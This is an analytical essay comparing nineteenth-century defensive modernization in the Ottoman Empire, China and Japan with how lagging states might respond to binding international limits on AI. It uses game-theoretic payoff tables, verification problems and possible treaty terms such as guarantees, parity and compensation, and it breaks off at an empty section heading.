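# Defensive modernization and the prospects for international AI governance

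## What defensive modernization means, and what a binding limit on AI would be

Defensive modernization is rapid reform of a country's army, economy and administration by a government that fears domination by stronger foreign powers. Historians use the term mainly for states that kept their formal independence while European empires expanded, above all the Ottoman Empire, China and Japan. The concept is relevant to artificial intelligence because many governments now believe their security depends on AI, and most of them are behind in it. If they reason as the nineteenth-century reformers did, they may see an international limit on AI as a way to keep them behind.

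Historians identify defensive modernization by a few features. Rulers modernize because they perceive a foreign threat. The state directs the change, whereas in Britain merchants and manufacturers drove most of it. Rulers also borrow selectively, copying foreign artillery, drill, schools or tax collection to stay independent while trying to leave alone whatever they want to protect.

The Ottoman drive began in the late eighteenth century under Sultan Selim III, and its best-known phase, the Tanzimat or "Reorganization", ran from 1839 to 1876. Qing China's "self-strengthening" movement lasted from 1860 to 1894–95, and the dynasty tried again from 1901 until its fall in 1911–12. Japan's drive dates from the Meiji Restoration of 1868. The Soviet drive began with the first five-year plan in 1928 and ran until the German invasion of 1941. It fits the term less well, since its planners also wanted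 to build socialism.

### The term and its critics

It is unclear who coined the phrase "defensive modernization". An early and influential use came in 1964, in *Political Modernization in Japan and Turkey*, a volume by the political scientists Robert Ward and Dankwart Rustow. According to *The Significance of the Kemalist Modernization for Modernization Theory*, an article on how American scholars wrote about Turkey, they used it to mean reform that a country's own rulers begin in response to a military threat from the West. Selçuk Esenbel's *Editor's introduction* (2006) to a journal issue on the two countries summarizes their conclusion that both had modernized successfully against the danger of colonization, under pragmatic leaders and with a strong military in a prominent role. Japan's "take-off" came between 1868 and 1890, and Turkey's between 1908 and 1928.

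Ward and Rustow attribute the forty-year gap partly to Japan's good fortune in not being a target of Western expansion, while Turkey stood in its path. On their account, the country under less pressure reformed earlier and went further, which is hard to reconcile with a simple view that more threat produces more reform. A threat gives rulers a reason to reform, but it can also deprive them of the money, territory and time that reform needs.

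The two editors wrote within modernization theory, a school of American social science that took the Western path as the model for every country, and this association has damaged the term's reputation. Esenbel reports the historian John Dower's criticism that these scholars stressed stability in Japan's modern history and passed over ultranationalism, aggression in Asia, the misery of the peasantry and the suppression of labour. His criticism is a useful warning that "defensive" describes a motive and is little guide to conduct. Japan's reformers feared Western empires, and Japan then built an empire of its own. The dispute among historians of Japan eventually became less heated. *Rethinking Modernization and Modernity in Japanese History* describes younger scholars who passionately attacked modernization theory in the 1970s and a smaller generation in the 1980s who mostly worked without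 it.

Altun (2022), in *A Critical Review of "Ottoman Modernization"*, goes further and rejects the word "modernization" altogether for the Ottomans. Modernization theory dates only from the 1950s, and Altun takes it to mean passively applying formulae from outside, whereas Ottoman officials devised their own answers to Western power and chose what to adopt. This objection to modernization theory has force, but it leaves the idea of *defensive* modernization largely intact, because that term describes selective borrowing by rulers who want to survive. The focus on rulers is harder to defend. Cem Emrence criticises histories of the late Ottoman Empire that centre on the state, and argues that the empire's regions followed distinct paths through the nineteenth century, so "the Ottoman response" refers only to the response of the government in Istanbul.

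Historians have also disagreed about whether to judge the Qing reformers by Japan's results. Paul Cohen, a historian of China, objected that the two countries did not start from the same point: "Modernization is not, after all, a horserace". Richard J. Smith, in *Reflections on the Comparative Study of Modernization in China and Japan*, replied that the reformers themselves kept measuring China against Japan. Li Hongzhang, the statesman who signed China's peace with Japan at Shimonoseki in 1895, was already doing so in 1872. Cohen may be right about how to write Chinese history, but Smith's point matters more when the subject is fear, because governments act on the gap they see. *Why Did Japan Succeed and China Fail?*, an essay for teachers, finds much the same range of attitudes to the West in both countries, from contempt to enthusiasm. It attributes the different results to the Meiji government's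 ability to build a centralized state, which involved more than borrowing from the West.

Scholars have since applied the term to Europe. *Defensive modernization in Germany and in the Habsburg Empire* (Wegner, 2016) uses it for reforms that began with the Napoleonic wars. The German historian Hans-Ulrich Wehler used it in a more negative sense in his 1973 book on the German Empire of 1871–1918. According to a review of *Zwischen Licht und Schatten*, a 2022 collection on the same empire, Wehler described an authoritarian state controlled by landowners, whose defensive modernization "from above" put Germany on the path to the Third Reich.

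Wehler's usage raises the question of whom the reforms defend. *The globalization dialectic*, the opening chapter of a book on economic development in the Middle East, likens the region's present-day elites, who adapt to global markets in order to keep power, to the "defensive modernizers" of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* describes how military modernization can strengthen rulers at home. In Europe, modern arms developed along with a wider modernization that also strengthened groups in society. Elsewhere, rulers acquired the arms quickly, before society had changed, and gained power relative to those groups. A government's warnings about foreign danger may therefore be both sincere and politically convenient, and outside observers will often find it hard to tell how much they are of each.

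Prussia's reforms of 1807–1813 followed its defeat by Napoleon at Jena in 1806. Age of Revolutions' *Battle of Jena* (2025) points out that officers had discussed or proposed all of these reforms before the battle, and that the army had already adopted a few. The defeat removed much of the resistance at court and in the high command. Foreign threats probably work similarly in other cases, seldom supplying the ideas for reform but changing who wins the argument over it at home.

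### What the term leaves out

Ordinary economic catch-up also involves copying richer countries, but its aim is higher income, and private firms can lead it without any foreign threat. A rough test is whether the government would keep the same pace, and still favor arsenals over consumer goods, if the threat disappeared.

In an arms race between equals, each side is threatened but can already build what the other builds, so they compete over numbers and improvements. In defensive modernization, the threatened state cannot yet make the weapons, train the officers or raise the taxes it needs, so it has to remake its institutions first. China's position in AI today has elements of both. Its companies already build models close to the best, which resembles an arms race, while its drive to make its own advanced chips looks much more like a nineteenth-century programme to build arsenals.

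A colonial ruler may introduce the same railways and schools, but chooses reforms to suit its own purposes. *The world and the West* (Curtin, 2000) therefore treats imperial rule in one part and "Varieties of Defensive Modernization" in another. Egypt moved from defensive modernization to imperial rule when Britain occupied it in 1882, after its own rulers had spent decades building a modern army.

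### Security dilemma, relative gains and lock-in

International relations scholars have names for several reasons a government that fears falling behind might refuse an agreement that would make everyone safer.

A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive measures make others less secure, so that they respond in kind. The classic account is political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). If one of two neighbours installs missile defences to protect its cities, the other can no longer count on being able to strike back, so it builds more missiles. The first then faces a larger arsenal than before, even though neither wanted a war. Jervis argued that the dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, and when each side can tell defensive measures, such as fortresses, from offensive ones, such as tank divisions.

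Relative gains are what a state gains from an agreement compared with what its rival gains. For example, a trade treaty might add 4 per cent to one country's income and 8 per cent to its rival's. Both would be richer, but the first government may refuse because it expects the rival to spend some of the difference on weapons.

A limit causes lock-in when it makes an existing gap between states permanent. If the leader in AI owns a million advanced chips and a latecomer owns 100,000, a treaty that freezes both stocks preserves a ten-to-one ratio for as long as it lasts. A common ceiling of one million chips would stop the leader from adding more but let the latecomer catch up. A latecomer might well reject the freeze and sign the ceiling, but it would first want to know whether anyone would sell it the other 900,000 chips. Export controls (national rules that restrict the sale or remote use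 of technology abroad) could prevent those purchases, and the ceiling would then work like a freeze. The ceiling would also create a relative-gains problem for the leader, which would lose its whole advantage if the latecomer caught up.

### What counts as a binding limit

A binding limit is a legal obligation between states that caps or forbids building, training or using something. For AI, it might cap the computing power used to train a single model, or ban training beyond some level of capability until developers can meet a safety standard. It might also forbid a particular use, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons.

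Most of what governments have agreed on AI is not legally binding. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised serious risks from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and promised to cooperate. The declaration contains no duty that a signatory could breach. A year later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a valuable limit in substance, but it is a political statement that either government can abandon without breaking any law.

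At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI developers voluntarily committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. On paper, this is stricter than anything states have accepted, but the companies set the thresholds themselves and can change them.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty, but it does not set a binding limit on AI. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it accept a legal duty to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not cap the size of the models they can train, and each party judges for itself whether a use of AI calls for a moratorium or a ban. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet in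 use, and parties need not apply it to the protection of national security.

American export controls on chips bind the companies that sell them and severely constrain China, but China never agreed to them; a leading country imposed them on a latecomer. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the definition of a binding limit because it prohibits certain uses, such as some forms of social scoring, across 27 countries. It requires the makers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, but sets no maximum on what they may build.

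As of December 2026, no treaty in force caps or forbids the development of frontier AI. Older treaties cover some of its possible uses. The Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, forbids its parties to develop biological weapons, with or without AI.

### Who is behind in AI

The United States is the leader because its companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models. China is the nearest latecomer. Its best models trail the American ones by months, a short gap by nineteenth-century standards, but it is further behind in making the advanced chips that future models depend on.

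Middle powers such as France, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India are behind the United States and China. Some have capable developers, like France's Mistral. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading laboratories, but an American company owns it. Most other states have no frontier developer and little prospect of one. Their citizens and ministries use American or Chinese services, or run models that developers have released for anyone to download.

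The ranking depends on what is measured. The Netherlands makes no frontier model, but its company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, so places like these have something to bargain with.

States that are behind in AI therefore don't all fear the same thing. A government that expects to catch up within a few years has the most to fear from lock-in. One that has no hope of leading may welcome a cap on the United States and China, and worry more about whether it can keep buying access to their models. A state with no AI industry gives up little by promising not to train giant models, though it may still object to a rule that others wrote.

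Does the fear behind defensive modernization now lead governments to reject binding limits on AI? Which past bargains eased that fear enough for a state that was behind to accept a limit and keep to it? One view is that competition between states rules out binding limits, whatever the terms. Another is that states that are behind will accept limits if the terms protect them from being kept behind. A third is that the AI race is overstated, and that governments would gain less from racing and lose less from slowing down than they claim.

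## The view that competition rules out binding limits

The oldest form of this view is a general argument about states, made by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Because states have no government above them, he argued, each must look after its own survival, and those that fail to copy the most successful states suffer for it. One of his examples was the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned wars in peacetime. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, the other continental powers and Japan copied it. Scholars call this copying emulation. Waltz thought governments could do otherwise, but would be worse off if they did.

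Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested a version of this idea on about 200 years of data, covering nearly 160 countries and twenty important technologies such as railways, telephones and tractors. Countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among several states than when a few dominated. They argue that new technology disrupts existing businesses, which lobby against it, and that leaders overrule the lobbyists when they are more afraid of foreign rivals. Much the same happened in Prussia after its defeat at Jena.

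These results are good evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption, but weaker evidence about treaties, because hardly anyone ever proposed an international limit on tractors. Milner and Solstad also set out to explain why adoption speeds up or slows down worldwide, not why some governments copy their neighbours and others don't.

### Dafoe and the opening of Japan

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, applied similar reasoning to technology in general in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Some historians say that technology only opens a door and people choose whether to walk through. Dafoe agrees that technology opens the door, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He argues that a society can ignore an invention for as long as its rivals do. Once one group gains an advantage from it, the others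 have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

Military competition can put strong pressure on governments even when wars are rare, because governments anticipate defeat. Dafoe compares this to aircraft designers testing wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of planes.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 250 years. They brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and Japan largely shut itself off from the West. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in steamships that could move against the wind, and demonstrated his cannon. When the Japanese asked if he would return with his ships, Perry replied that he would bring more. Within fifteen years the old regime had fallen and reformers were copying the West. Dafoe concludes that Japan chose its own path, but only for as long as Western powers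 let it.

Dafoe overstates one detail when he says that Japan forgot how to make firearms, since villagers went on using matchlock guns to hunt and to protect their crops. His broader point still holds, because matchlocks could not have held off Perry's squadron. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the more important qualification that Japan is an island, and that a country on the Asian steppe could not have ignored its neighbours' weapons for so long. Dafoe chose the case partly because it is unusually clear, and admits that most others are less clear.

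### The argument as applied to AI

In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI gives decisive military and economic power.
2. A lead in AI lasts, or grows.
3. No authority above states can enforce a promise to hold back.
4. A state that holds back alone risks domination by one that does not.

If all four are true, a government that puts survival first will refuse a binding limit, or sign one and break it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that if companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on. He sees no way to persuade them otherwise, because the technology is so valuable and anyone could do so little to enforce a deal. Anthropic competes in this race, so Amodei is not a neutral source, but officials in several governments reason the same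 way.

A simple game shows why the conclusion holds even if no one is aggressive or foolish. Each of two states decides whether to limit its AI development or build without limits. Higher numbers are better for the state that receives them.

| | State B limits | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State A limits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **State A builds** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

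If State B limits, State A gets 3 by limiting and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by limiting and 2 by building. A therefore does better by building whatever B does, and B's position is identical. Both build and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both limited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Trust reduces A's incentive to build but does not remove it. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will keep its promise to limit, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from limiting and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, from building. Building is therefore better by 2 − *p*. When A is sure that B will cheat, building is better by 2, and A's only motive is fear of being left with 0. When A trusts B completely, building is still better by 1, and A's motive is the temptation to get ahead while B holds back.

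The argument applies to any payoffs under which a state prefers leading alone to a mutual limit, a mutual limit to a race, and a race to being left behind. Inspections, penalties or repeated dealings can change that order and make limits possible, but people who hold this view doubt that governments could arrange them for AI.

### Objections and replies

Dafoe himself co-wrote one of the best objections to the claim that AI gives decisive power. Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer, which have uses across the whole economy, affect military strength broadly, indirectly and after a delay. If AI is like electricity, a country two years behind is in no danger of conquest. The usual reply is that AI, unlike electricity, could do research. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at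 Oxford, reviews work by economists who think AI could help generate new ideas, so that each gain in productivity leads to the next. Even if AI affects military strength slowly, the effect would still arrive. The electricity comparison therefore weakens the case for racing this year, but it gives a latecomer little reason to accept a cap that might last for decades.

The claim that leads last is hard to reconcile with emulation theory. If states copy what works, leads should shrink, and Japan, helpless in 1853, rivaled the Western powers within several decades. Supporters of the view reply that copying may come too late. Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, takes this possibility seriously in *Proving the Negative*. He notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and on each side's ability to destroy the other. A lead in AI that turned into a lasting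 monopoly would remove that basis for restraint, because the leader would have no reason to give up the monopoly. Nobody knows whether such a monopoly is possible. Daley thinks that while both sides are unsure, they may at least agree to warn each other of large training runs, which he regards as a weaker bargain than a cap.

Critics can answer the claim that nobody can enforce a promise by pointing to the many treaties that states keep without a world government. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so civilian uses alone cannot explain why agreements fail. States keep such agreements largely because they watch each other and can respond to cheating. But with AI the response might come too late. Daley points out that if inspectors find a forbidden training run only after the developer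 has finished and copied the model, they learn of the violation too late to give warning.

The last premise, that holding back alone is dangerous, is probably true of many military technologies, but under a treaty a state does not hold back alone. Japan gave up modern weapons without any agreement binding the United States to do the same. Wiblin also asked whether the pressure applies to a country like Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours and does not plan its cities around the threat of invasion. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a great deal, but replied that warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics. He gave the example of Britain's locally run power stations, which in his account survived until the Second World War made them too expensive. Parliament had ordered a national grid in 1926, so this example is weaker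 than he suggests.

A better reply is that if one state secretly cheats on a mutual limit, the limit binds only the other state, which then gets the payoff of 0 in the game. How much this should worry a government depends on whether it can tell what its rival is doing.

### Telling civilian AI from military AI

Limits on AI are difficult to verify because the same chips, and often the same model, can serve a bank and an air force. Vaynman and Volpe separate two problems with technologies that have both civilian and military uses. The first is that observers may struggle to tell those uses apart. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones, so a treaty on drones would need much closer inspection. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is used widely, foreign inspectors who come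 to check one thing will learn about many others.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies. Long-range ballistic missiles are easy to recognise and have few other uses, and states have managed to limit them. Military and civilian nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but the range of uses is narrow, so governments could tolerate intrusive inspections. Drones, cyber weapons and space systems are hard to distinguish from civilian technology and are widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", and attempts to agree limits failed for almost every technology in it.

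General-purpose AI looks like a strong candidate for the dead zone, though Daley gives some reasons for hope. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a large industrial site that uses a lot of power, and its parts come from a concentrated supply chain. Yet the same cluster may run permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a threshold could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. If a government fears this, it will restrict access, and its rival will become more doubtful and demand still more access.

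Kot connects the problem to the security dilemma. He argues that governments judge the country that owns a technology as well as the technology itself, and he highlights how far the country's private companies answer to the state and how closely its civilian and military industries work together. In China, Xi Jinping has tied companies more closely to the state and civilian industry more closely to military industry for the sake of national security. Since the 1990s the United States had approved exports of dual-use goods to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. As American officials lost confidence that they could tell the two apart, this policy gave way to country-wide restrictions on advanced technology. The October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment were a major step.

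Washington described the 2022 controls as a response to China's military modernisation, but Kot quotes analysts who saw them as an attempt to stop China becoming an economic equal. A Chinese official could reasonably agree with those analysts and conclude that China needs to make its own chips, and American officials would then see that effort as a further military threat. Each side finds it harder to believe that the other is limiting itself, so in the game *p* falls and the advantage of building rises from 1 towards 2.

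Kot studied a single case, and he warns that the contrast between a free-market America and a state-run China can be too neat. His thesis concentrates on how Washington sees Beijing, but the same problem exists in how Beijing sees Washington, since leading American developers have taken Pentagon contracts. If Kot is right, though, part of the rivalry comes from misperception, and better information could ease it. That is more encouraging than the belief that every state wants as much power as it can get.

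### Steering, and what would refute the view

Dafoe argues that individual decisions matter a great deal in the short run and on a small scale, while competition restricts which ways of life survive in the long run. Within those limits, people can sometimes change the order in which technologies arrive. Engineers could have invented the seat belt before the car, and he sees research on AI safety as a similar effort. He warns that steering is hard because it requires finding two workable paths and foreseeing where each leads. He also describes global coordination as "almost a necessary and sufficient condition" for AI to turn out well. So a reader could accept everything Dafoe says about Japan and still work for a treaty. Those who use his argument to dismiss treaties are also claiming that AI will not leave enough time for one.

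Other critics doubt that competition leaves so few paths open. In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas collects examples of premodern societies whose technology developed in surprisingly different directions, and infers that more paths are workable than people tend to assume. But these societies often had little contact with each other, so their variety is weaker evidence about two nuclear powers that follow each other's progress month by month.

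The claim that competition rules out binding limits would be refuted if a state accepted and kept to a limit on a technology that it could have built and believed its security depended on, even though a rival could cheat. Signing a treaty would not be enough, since the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. For AI, the clearest test would be whether the United States and China both kept to a cap with inspections after one of them saw a chance to pull ahead. Governments' refusals so far are weaker evidence for the claim than they seem, because a state might also refuse a limit if the terms were bad or if it misjudged the race.

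Supporters of the view should also say in advance which technologies count as decisive. Otherwise they can dismiss any successful treaty by saying that it covered something unimportant. They need to say how soon competition would break a limit as well. Dafoe says that pressure from competitors wins "eventually", and in Japan that took more than two centuries. Many supporters of a limit on AI would be content with one that lasted twenty years, so the view has to rule that out too.

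## The view that states behind will accept limits on the right terms

A government that refuses one limit on AI might accept another. People who hold the bargaining view think a state that is behind refuses because it fears that its rival will cheat, attack it while it is weak, or keep it behind permanently. A treaty can include terms that ease those fears. Competition between states then makes an agreement harder to reach but not impossible.

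Governments sometimes leave such an agreement off their list of options. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about extending a railway from Quetta, in British India, to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three outcomes: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both do. He thought letting Russia build alone was the worst, so he recommended building. Jervis points out that he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

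### Why a bargain should exist, and why it can fail

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) gave a general reason to expect a bargain. He argued that because war is costly and risky, there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Each can expect 40 from a war, so both do better under any division that gives each more than 40.

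In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) apply the same reasoning to weapons, on which the world spent about $2.7 trillion in 2016. Rivals could save the money they would spend on an arms race by agreeing to the settlement it would have produced.

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders miss such settlements. First, each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to bluff. Second, a state may be unable to convince its rival that it will keep the deal once it has the reason and power to break it, which is called a commitment problem.

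*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power make commitment problems dangerous. A state that is weak today but will be strong tomorrow can promise to be moderate, but its rival knows that it will want more once it is strong. In one of Powell's simplest cases, the declining state prefers to fight at once if the coming shift is large compared with the cost of war. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and both states care a great deal about the future, the declining state prefers to fight when the other side's chance of winning will rise by more than 25 percentage points, while a smaller shift leaves room for a deal.

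This problem could arise on both sides of an AI treaty. Washington might fear that China would respect a cap only until it caught up, while Beijing might fear that the United States would keep its promises only until an American laboratory built something that made China's objections irrelevant. Powell's result also suggests a reason to limit the speed of AI development, since slower progress would shift power more slowly and make promises more believable.

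Better information would not always help. By 1939 Britain had learned enough about Hitler's aims to conclude that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. Kot may be right to hope that the American and Chinese governments partly misperceive each other, but a government that saw its rival clearly could still decide not to trust it.

Countries could have something to bargain over even if only one of them can lead in AI, though some people think otherwise. Powell argues that two states could in principle draw lots for a prize they cannot divide, with odds that match their chances in a war, and both would expect to do better than by fighting. But the loser might not accept the result, which is again a commitment problem.

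### The game with inspections, a guarantee and compensation

In the basic game, each state did better by building than by limiting, no matter how much the two trusted each other. Now suppose they sign a treaty with inspections. Inspectors catch a violation with probability *d*, after which both states build and get 2 each. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what governments would gain or lose under an AI treaty.

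Let *d*, the chance that inspectors catch a cheater, be 0.8, and let *p* again be the chance that State B complies. If both states comply, State A gets 3. If A complies and B cheats, A gets 2 when inspectors catch B and 0 when they don't, an average of 1.6. If A cheats and B complies, A gets 2 if caught and 4 if not, an average of 2.4. If both cheat, each gets 2. Complying is therefore worth 1.6 + 1.4*p* to A and cheating is worth 2 + 0.4*p*, so A does better by complying if *p* is above 0.4.

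Accepting limits is worthwhile when *p* is greater than 2(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of violations that inspectors catch. If they catch only half, *p* would have to exceed 1, so even complete trust is not enough.

A security guarantee helps A when B cheats and the inspectors miss it. For example, protection from a powerful ally might raise A's payoff in that case from 0 to 1. Lock-in instead reduces what a latecomer gets when everybody complies. If the treaty freezes an existing gap, mutual limits might give the latecomer 2.2 instead of 3. Compensation worth 0.8, provided only while both sides comply, would bring this back to 3.

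| Terms, with *d* = 0.8 | Value of limiting | Value of building | Limiting pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections only | 1.6 + 1.4*p* | 2 + 0.4*p* | *p* is above 0.4 |
| Inspections and a guarantee | 1.8 + 1.2*p* | 2 + 0.4*p* | *p* is above 0.25 |
| Lock-in | 1.6 + 0.6*p* | 2 + 0.4*p* | never |
| Lock-in and a guarantee | 1.8 + 0.4*p* | 2 + 0.4*p* | never |
| Lock-in and compensation | 1.6 + 1.4*p* | 2 + 0.4*p* | *p* is above 0.4 |

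Even with the guarantee, a latecomer that trusted its rival completely would cheat on a treaty that freezes the gap, because its average payoff would be 2.4 from cheating and only 2.2 from complying. A leader's offer of protection therefore does not address a government's fear of lock-in. Much better inspections could work instead of compensation, but they would have to catch more than 90 per cent of violations.

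The leader must also still prefer the freeze after compensating the latecomer. If it began with 3 and gave up 0.8, it would be left with 2.2 and have the same reason to cheat as the latecomer had. The bargain works if the freeze gives the leader an extra gain that it can share, or if the leader loses less by helping than the latecomer gains.

Paying the compensation in instalments makes the bargain more stable. If a latecomer that cheats undetected also keeps the compensation, the trust it needs rises from 0.4 to about 0.48. Jervis recommends dividing a large deal into a series of small ones, so that each side can check what the other has done before going further and loses little if the other cheats.

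Catching a violation is useless if nobody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of violations but governments respond to only half of those, the effective value of *d* is 0.4, and no level of trust makes limiting worthwhile. Better inspection technology would not solve the problem the think tank describes, which is a lack of political will.

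### Inspections that reveal too much

Governments could raise *d* by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but they seldom agree to this. Coe and Vaynman explain why with a model of two states, one that might arm and another that watches it. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much about other military matters that the watching state is tempted to use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces. When no level of inspection meets both requirements, no deal that depends on inspections is possible.

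Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections could show whether a state was complying and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A state that cheated would gain no head start, because its rival would see the violation at once and be no worse off than without a treaty. On this account, distrust alone does not prevent arms control, because sufficiently close inspection can make up for it.

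Their most detailed example is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and sites connected with the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Saddam therefore had a reason to keep inspectors out even when there were no weapons to find. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

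Iraq is a less clear example than Coe and Vaynman suggest, because Saddam planned to restart the programmes when sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have stopped him. But it still shows how a government can look guilty when it is partly protecting itself from attack.

The severity of the problem depends on what else an inspector would see. A commercial data centre may hold few military secrets, but one that also serves an intelligence agency holds many, so governments could make inspections safer by keeping commercial and intelligence work in separate data centres. Better sensors can also help. Under the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, a sensor at a factory could show whether a missile leaving it was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Coe and Vaynman also suggest having a neutral body carry out inspections, though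 the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a government might not trust one.

Coe and Vaynman observe that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a cap of zero, because a state that secretly built a few more would gain less. By the same reasoning, an AI cap that left both sides with strong models might need fewer inspections than a ban, unless slightly exceeding the cap brought a decisive advantage.

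### What kind of agreement on AI

Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, identify four arrangements that could govern military uses of advanced AI:

- A few states keep the technology, agree on rules for using it, and compensate the states they exclude. They call this "NPT+", after the 1968 treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons.
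- All states, including the leaders, accept limits that others can verify.
- An international body holds a monopoly on the most advanced AI.
- One state pulls so far ahead that it dominates the rest.

They consider NPT+ the most feasible because it has the strongest precedent and spares the leading states from intrusive inspections. It would also preserve the existing balance of power, and they concede that it might entrench that balance. So the arrangement easiest for leaders to accept is also the most likely to make latecomers fear being locked into a weaker position, and it would need to compensate them generously.

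Verifiable limits would treat states more equally, but the historical record is discouraging. Emery‑Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers accepted verifiable limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The major powers that signed the Biological Weapons Convention had a substitute, because they either had nuclear weapons or relied on allies that did. The lack of a clear case is the best historical evidence against a bargain between the United States and China. It isn't conclusive, because there have been few attempts and some may have failed over poor terms.

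The chances of agreement may depend on timing. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think governments are more willing to accept limits while they are unsure who will win the race, because any of them might lose. According to *Enemies in Agreement*, New Books Network's summary of a 2026 book by Vaynman, uncertainty caused by changes of leadership or social unrest can also make arms control between adversaries possible.

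### Five kinds of term

*A security guarantee* is a promise by a stronger state or group of states to defend another. It addresses a state's fear of being attacked or dominated while it is weak. Jervis describes a proposed scheme in white-ruled Rhodesia that would have guaranteed a fair price for their property to white residents who left. The scheme would have encouraged them to stay, because nobody would have needed to rush out before prices collapsed. In the same way, a state that knows it can survive being cheated can wait to see whether its rival complies.

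*Parity or an agreed ratio* addresses the fear of lock-in. Parity means rough equality in whatever the treaty limits, such as advanced chips. A ratio fixes a proportion, such as one chip for the latecomer to every two for the leader. That ratio can be a real concession to a latecomer that would otherwise have a tenth as many chips as the leader, but an insult to one that expects to catch up. Latecomers have reason to look closely at the numbers, because governments also negotiate to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims, disarmament, stability and advantage, and shows how President Nixon's negotiators combined them in the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

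*Access to technology* addresses the fear of losing civilian benefits, such as new medicines or more productive industry. The leader may be able to provide it cheaply, since an AI model is expensive to train but can cost only cents per use. But the supplier can later threaten to cut off access. Jervis notes that governments sometimes resist profitable cooperation because it gives others this kind of leverage, so a latecomer may prefer owning chips to renting a service.

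*Money and extra time* address poorer states' fear that a limit will burden them more than they can bear. Money can pay for inspections or replace income from an industry the treaty restricts. A later deadline lets a state catch up or adjust before the limit applies.

*Recognition of equal status* addresses the fear of being humiliated or living under rules that others wrote. It might mean the same legal duties for everyone, a real vote in the body that runs the treaty, or inspections in the leading countries too. Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons. Recognition costs little money, but leading governments often value their rank and may be slow to share it.

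Even if some mix of these terms would satisfy every government, each has a reason to hold out for a better mix. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* calls this a basic trade-off between the shared benefits of cooperation and each side's wish for the best possible deal.

### Whether a guarantee can be trusted

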